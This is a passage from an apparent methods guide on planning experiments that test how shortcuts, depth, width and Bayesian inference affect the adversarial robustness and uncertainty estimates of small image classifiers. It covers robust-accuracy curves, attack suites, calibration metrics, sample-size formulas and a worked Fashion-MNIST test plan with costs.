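Adding only shortcuts to the plain two-block network has no effect, and adding only depth loses 10 points. A tester who tried each change separately would keep the original network and never try both together, which reaches 68%. The crossed design shows that shortcuts add nothing at two blocks but 18 points at six. Cazenavette and colleagues saw a similar pattern at their smaller width, where the advantage of shortcuts was clearest in the deeper networks.

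Depth and width may interact as well. Zhang and colleagues estimated from the training data how a new residual block should change a network's internal features, and checked whether the test data supported a change in the same direction. The training and test directions agreed more often in wider networks, so adding depth may help more reliably when the network is wide. They stress that width brings this benefit only under certain conditions.

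The crossed design also makes better use of the trained networks. One can estimate the average effect of shortcuts by comparing the four residual architectures with the four plain ones, and use the same eight networks to estimate the effects of depth and width. The same data can be used to estimate how Bayesian inference changes the effect of shortcuts. For each combination of depth and width, one subtracts the effect of shortcuts in the ordinary networks from their effect under, for example, mean-field inference. This gives four estimates of the interaction, and their average is a fair summary if they are all similar. If the interaction appears only in the deep networks, the results should be reported separately for each depth, because the average would hide the difference.

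## Measurements, number of training runs and a worked test plan

The crossed design determines which networks to train, but a tester must also decide what to measure and how many times to train each one. A different perturbation budget can reverse a ranking of the networks, and with three training runs per network, a tester will usually miss a difference of 2 points.

### Robust accuracy across budgets

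Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks that shared one small convolutional architecture but differed in training. These are their results, converted to robust accuracy:

| Training | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
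| Training with a robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide-margin training | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best of the three defences at a perturbation budget of 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Testing a few more budgets does not guarantee a fair ranking. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two separate sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

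A safer approach is to measure the whole curve of robust accuracy, from a budget of zero up to the point where every network fails. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes two ways to do this, both based on d, the smallest change that fools the network on a given image. Some attacks search for d directly. With a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, a binary search over budgets finds d approximately. Robust accuracy at budget ε is then the share of images with d above ε, counting d as zero for images the network already gets wrong.

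The average height of the curve summarises it in one number:

average robust accuracy = average of min(d, ε_max) / ε_max

Here ε_max is the budget at which even the most robust network fails, and it must be the same for all networks. In the earlier example of a floor effect, networks A and B both scored zero at a budget of 0.30, although B withstood changes twice as large. With ε_max = 0.20, their average robust accuracies are 30% and 60%, which reflects the twofold difference. The networks' accuracy curves can still cross without the averages showing it, so the tester should publish the curves too.

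The curves of real defences often cross. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 20 robust CIFAR-10 networks at a range of limits on the Euclidean length of the change, and 17 moved by at least five places as the limit varied. Under a per-pixel limit, all ten of their ImageNet networks moved by at least two places. They saw only one pair of curves cross beyond the standard per-pixel budget, so most of that reordering happened at smaller budgets.

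### Attack suites and attacks on the uncertainty

The four attacks in AutoAttack have fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third searches for the nearest decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and changes square patches of the image at random. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced the suite, reports that individual attacks sometimes failed badly, but at least one of the four worked well on every classifier tested. Two attacks can give the same robust accuracy but succeed on different images, so together they find more failures than either alone.

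AutoAttack tests one budget at a time and doesn't measure how close it comes to the strongest possible attack. Scionis and colleagues built an alternative from several attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the model. At the standard budgets, it lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack under a Euclidean limit, but AutoAttack was 0.2 points stronger under a per-pixel limit. Their attacks all rely on gradients, so an architecture whose gradients vanish could look more robust than it is. A good test would therefore use a smallest-change search to trace the curve of accuracy against budget, and run AutoAttack at a few budgets as a check.

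For a Bayesian network, both attacks should target the averaged prediction. AutoAttack applies softmax itself, so the tester should give it the logarithms of the averaged probabilities, which softmax turns back into the same probabilities. Another useful check is to run the attacks with a budget of 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, which lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. True accuracy on ten equally common classes then cannot exceed 10%, so a higher measured score means that the attack has failed.

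Attacks on the label alone can also give a misleading picture of the uncertainty. Feng and colleagues designed PGD+, which spends 40 steps changing the label and then 40 steps lowering the uncertainty, while staying within the budget around the original image. These are the scores on their detection test with digits:

| Inference, same small convolutional network | PGD on the label | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|
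| Function-space inference | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Mean-field inference | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MC dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% |

The second attack reverses the order of the three methods. It was slightly weaker than the first against MC dropout, although its designers intended it to be stronger. The tester should run both attacks on every network and report the lower score for each.

### Scoring the uncertainty estimates

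Negative log-likelihood is a good main measure because no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities. *JUCAL* (2026) contrasts it with calibration error in this respect. However, a few confident mistakes can dominate negative log-likelihood. If a network gives the true label a probability of 0.0001 on 1% of images, those images add 0.09 to the average. Under attack, the measure mostly reflects how confident the errors are. In the tests by Feng and colleagues, attacked networks often scored around 10, while giving all ten classes equal probability would score 2.3.

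Calibration error has a bias that depends on accuracy. Even if a network is perfectly calibrated, the share of correct answers in each bin differs from the average confidence by chance. For m predictions per bin and accuracy a, the expected gap is about 0.8 × √(a(1 − a)/m). With 10,000 images and similar confidence on all of them, two perfectly calibrated networks would appear to have these errors:

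| Accuracy | 15 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| 70% | 1.4% | 3.7% |

The less accurate network looks worse calibrated, although neither network has any calibration error. With 1,000 images, all four figures would be about three times as large. Using very few bins makes the estimated error too low, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins grows with the number of images.

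Newer estimators avoid bins. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, compare predictions that have neighbouring confidence values. *V-ECE* (2026) trains a second classifier to correct the probabilities, and for the usual form of calibration error this classifier only has to get the direction of each correction right. However, Chatterjee and Barber note that no method can estimate calibration error with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data, so calibration error should be a secondary measure. It should be reported before and after temperature scaling, because Minderer and colleagues found that simple over- or underconfidence can hide consistent differences between model families.

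To measure coverage for a classifier, one can list the labels from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to at least 95%, then count how often the list contains the true label. Average list length also matters, because a list of all ten labels always contains the true one. The fair target for coverage is the average total probability of the lists, which can exceed 95%. For example, if a network gives one label a probability of 0.99, the list has only that label and should be right 99% of the time.

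Estimates of mutual information depend on the number of posterior samples, because a few samples can agree by chance even where the full posterior contains disagreement. As with groups of networks, S samples capture on average only about (S − 1)/S of the disagreement. Vadera and colleagues could store 49 samples for ResNet-50 and 12 for the Wide ResNet, which would make the estimates about 2% and 8% too low. Every architecture should therefore get the same number of samples. Samples from one slow-moving chain also provide less information than the same number of independent samples.

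AUROC and the average difference in uncertainty can rank networks differently on detecting unfamiliar images. In Kirsch's width test, the ensemble of networks 64 times as wide had a higher AUROC (0.848 against 0.824) but a smaller average gap in mutual information between clothing and digits (0.104 against 0.188). A practical score to report beside AUROC is the share of unfamiliar images flagged at a threshold that flags 5% of familiar ones.

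Accuracy with refusals depends on both a network's plain accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty estimates. For a network with accuracy a, the average over all refusal rates is a if refusals are random and a − a ln a if they are perfect. If one network has an accuracy of 90% and averages 95% with refusals, and another has 85% and averages 94%, the first achieves 53% of its possible gain over random refusals and the second 65%. The second network's uncertainty estimates are therefore better at identifying its mistakes, despite its lower score.

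Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5% as the best and worst possible averages for this score when half of the inputs are successful attacks. Those limits assume that accuracy changes linearly with the share of inputs refused, r. With a perfect detector, accuracy is 0.5/(1 − r), so the limits are closer to 85% and 15%. When Feng and colleagues altered images of house numbers to look familiar to CIFAR-10 networks, all three Bayesian approximations scored about 15%. This is close to the minimum, so the test could not distinguish between them.

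### How many training runs

Two runs of the same network differ because of random starting weights and the order of the training data. If scores have a standard deviation of σ between runs, detecting a difference δ between two networks takes

runs per network = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a true difference of δ, at 80%. For σ = 1.5 points and δ = 2 points, the formula gives 8.8, which rounds up to 9 runs per architecture. The tester has to estimate σ from the same runs, which raises the number to 10. With three runs per architecture, the power would be only about 37%. An observed difference would have to reach 2.4 points to count as significant, so studies that detected a true 2-point difference would overestimate it.

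The value of 1.5 is only a starting assumption. In Feng and colleagues' FGSM tests, the spread was often between 1 and 2 points but reached 5.6 in one case. Peng and colleagues found a spread of at most 0.15 points in adversarially trained ImageNet networks. Since the number of runs grows with the square of the spread, σ = 3 would require 36 runs. A pilot with five runs in each of four cells (combinations of architectural features) could still give an estimate of σ that is off by a third in either direction, so the plan needs some margin.

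In the crossed design, the average effect of a feature compares four cells with four others, so three runs per cell put 12 runs on each side. An interaction is harder to estimate. If shortcuts add 1 point at two blocks and 3 points at six, the interaction is 2 points, and estimating it means comparing four averages of two cells each. For r runs per cell, the variances are

average effect: σ²/(2r)

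interaction between two features: 2σ²/r

The second is four times the first. Comparing a feature's effect in Bayesian and ordinary networks falls in between, because each of the four averages covers four cells. The table gives the runs per cell needed to detect 2 points, first for a single test and then with a correction for 12 tests:

| Quantity | One test | Twelve tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a feature | 3 | 4 |
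| Difference in its effect between Bayesian and ordinary networks | 5 | 8 |
| Interaction between two features | 9 | 16 |

Some statistics software reports half the difference of differences as the interaction. A tester who overlooked this would plan for an interaction of the wrong size.

### Error from the test images

The choice of test images also adds error. At 50% accuracy, the standard error of a single score on n images is √(0.5 × 0.5/n), or 1.6 points for 1,000 images and 0.5 for 10,000. Studies whose attacks need a lot of compute often use only about 1,000. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), for example, ran AutoAttack at several budgets on 1,024 images.

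Testing two networks on the same images reduces the sampling error in the difference between their accuracies, because some images are hard for both. If exactly one of the networks is right on 20% of the images, the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.45 with 10,000. If each network were tested on a separate set of images, the standard errors would be 2.2 and 0.7 points.

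More training runs cannot remove the error that comes from the choice of test images. If a test set contains unusually many images that suit residual networks, every residual run will score better on it. The analysis must therefore treat both runs and images as samples from larger populations. Treating 10 runs on 10,000 images as 100,000 independent results would make the intervals far too narrow.

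### A worked plan

The following plan uses Fashion-MNIST. Its clothing images have the same 28 × 28 format as MNIST's handwritten digits but are harder to classify, so accuracy is further from its maximum.

1. **Cells.** Train the eight small architectures of the crossed design, which vary shortcuts, depth and fully connected width, and the four size controls.
2. **Data.** Set aside 5,000 training images for tuning. For each run, draw 10,000 of the remaining 55,000 at random and use them for every architecture and method. Varying the data matters for the sampler, since the exact posterior would give identical predictions in every run on the same data.
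3. **Inference.** For each architecture, fit an ordinary network, a deep ensemble of five, MC dropout, mean-field inference and a full-data sampler with 10 chains. Tune each separately, with the same number of trials. Use 100 posterior samples for every prediction with dropout, mean-field inference and the sampler.
4. **Runs.** Do 10 per cell. This covers the first two rows of the table above with the correction for 12 tests. Interactions between features remain exploratory.
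5. **Inputs.** Test on 10,000 clean images, the same images with fixed amounts of blur, noise and rotation, and attacked versions. Handwritten digits serve as unfamiliar inputs, both unaltered and altered to lower the network's uncertainty.
6. **Attacks.** Trace the budget curve with 40-step PGD and a binary search, using 10 posterior samples per step. Run AutoAttack on 1,000 images and PGD+ on all 10,000, at three budgets fixed after the pilot.
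7. **Primary outcomes.** For robustness, use average robust accuracy over the budget curve. For uncertainty, use negative log-likelihood, averaged equally over clean and shifted images. All other scores are secondary.

The plan tests three features on two primary outcomes. For each combination, it tests the feature's effect under the sampler and the difference between that effect and the one in ordinary networks, which makes 12 tests. If the tests were independent and there were no true effects, testing each at the 5% level would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by 12 keeps that chance below 5% and means using 99.6% confidence intervals.

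The smallest difference that matters must also be chosen in advance. For robustness, 2 points is reasonable, slightly below the typical gain of 3 points from rearranging depth and width in adversarially trained networks. The choice is harder for log-likelihood because, as Vadera and colleagues note, its absolute values are not easy to interpret. A difference of 0.02 means that one network gives the true label about 2% more probability on a typical image. If log-likelihood varies by 0.015 between runs, the ratio of spread to difference is the same as for robustness, so 10 runs are again enough. The pilot should be used to check the assumed spread.

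The analysis first averages each score within a cell and run. It then fits a model with one term per cell and one per training sample, which gives the standard error due to runs. For the standard error due to images, it averages over runs, calculates the effect for each image, and divides the standard deviation of these effects by √10,000. The total standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. This slightly overstates the uncertainty because both errors include the same residual noise.

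If the image-level standard deviation is 10 points, the error due to images is 0.1 points. The intervals for robustness would then be about ±1.0 points for a feature's average effect and ±1.4 points for the difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks. The plan would have nearly a 90% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference between Bayesian and ordinary networks, and about a 75% chance of ruling out a difference that large if there were none.

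### Estimated cost

These figures are estimates for one modern graphics processor that sustains 5 trillion operations per second on such small networks:

| Stage | Assumption | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 120 posteriors, 10 chains each, 20,000 passes through the data per chain | 430 |
| Other training and tuning | 1,680 networks at 3.5 minutes each | 100 |
| Attacks | Averaged predictions, three budgets for AutoAttack and PGD+ | 130 |
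| Total | | 660 |

Doubling the total to allow for the pilot and failed runs gives about 1,300 hours, or roughly $3,300 at $2.50 an hour. The sampler's running time is the most uncertain part of the estimate. If chains need 100,000 passes to give reproducible predictions, the total before doubling rises to about 2,400 hours. The number of passes AutoAttack needs depends on the network. Scionis and colleagues counted between 183 and 7,566 per image, with the fewest for networks that failed immediately. The estimate uses the maximum.

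### Decision rules

The verdict for each planned test depends on where its confidence interval lies. For robustness, the rules are:

| Interval for the effect | Example, in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely beyond 2 on one side of zero | 2.3 to 4.3 | For an effect, and large enough to matter |
| Excludes zero and extends past 2 | 0.6 to 2.6 | For an effect, but perhaps too small to matter |
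| Entirely between −2 and 2 | −0.7 to 1.3 | Against an effect that matters |
| Includes zero and extends past 2 or −2 | −0.4 to 2.4 | Undecided |

Negative effects follow the same rules with the signs reversed. For log-likelihood, the rules use 0.02 instead of 2 points. A non-significant result alone is not evidence against an effect, because the case in the last row would also produce one.

A gain from depth or width counts as an effect of that feature only if the network also beats its size control by the same rules. A robustness result counts only if accuracy falls to chance at a budget of 0.5 and AutoAttack lowers accuracy by at most 1 point more than PGD does on the same images at the same budget. If AutoAttack exceeds that margin, the tester must strengthen the PGD search and repeat it on every network. If two halves of the sampler's chains give clearly different averaged predictions,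 every result that relies on that posterior is undecided.

### Checking larger networks and other data

A positive result on 12 small networks might hold only for clothing images or for networks of that size. The check that needs the least compute is to repeat the plan on handwritten digits with the same architectures and rules. Accuracy will be close to 99%, so differences in log-likelihood may be too small to detect, but the budget curve should still be informative.

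The next stage uses CIFAR-10 to compare plain and residual networks at two depths, up to about 20 layers. It uses a small-batch sampler that the tester has first checked against the full-data sampler. The tester carries forward only the effects that passed the first stage. If only one effect passed, the 5% significance level needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and five runs in each of the four cells are enough to detect an average effect of 2 points. Detecting an interaction between Bayesian inference and the feature would take about nine runs per cell.

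The effect carries over if it has the same direction and its interval excludes zero. If the interval lies entirely between −2 and 2, the first result holds only for small networks or simple images. To tell which, the tester could adapt the small networks to colour images and train them on CIFAR-10. If the effect is missing there too, the data are the more likely reason, but if it reappears, network size is more likely.
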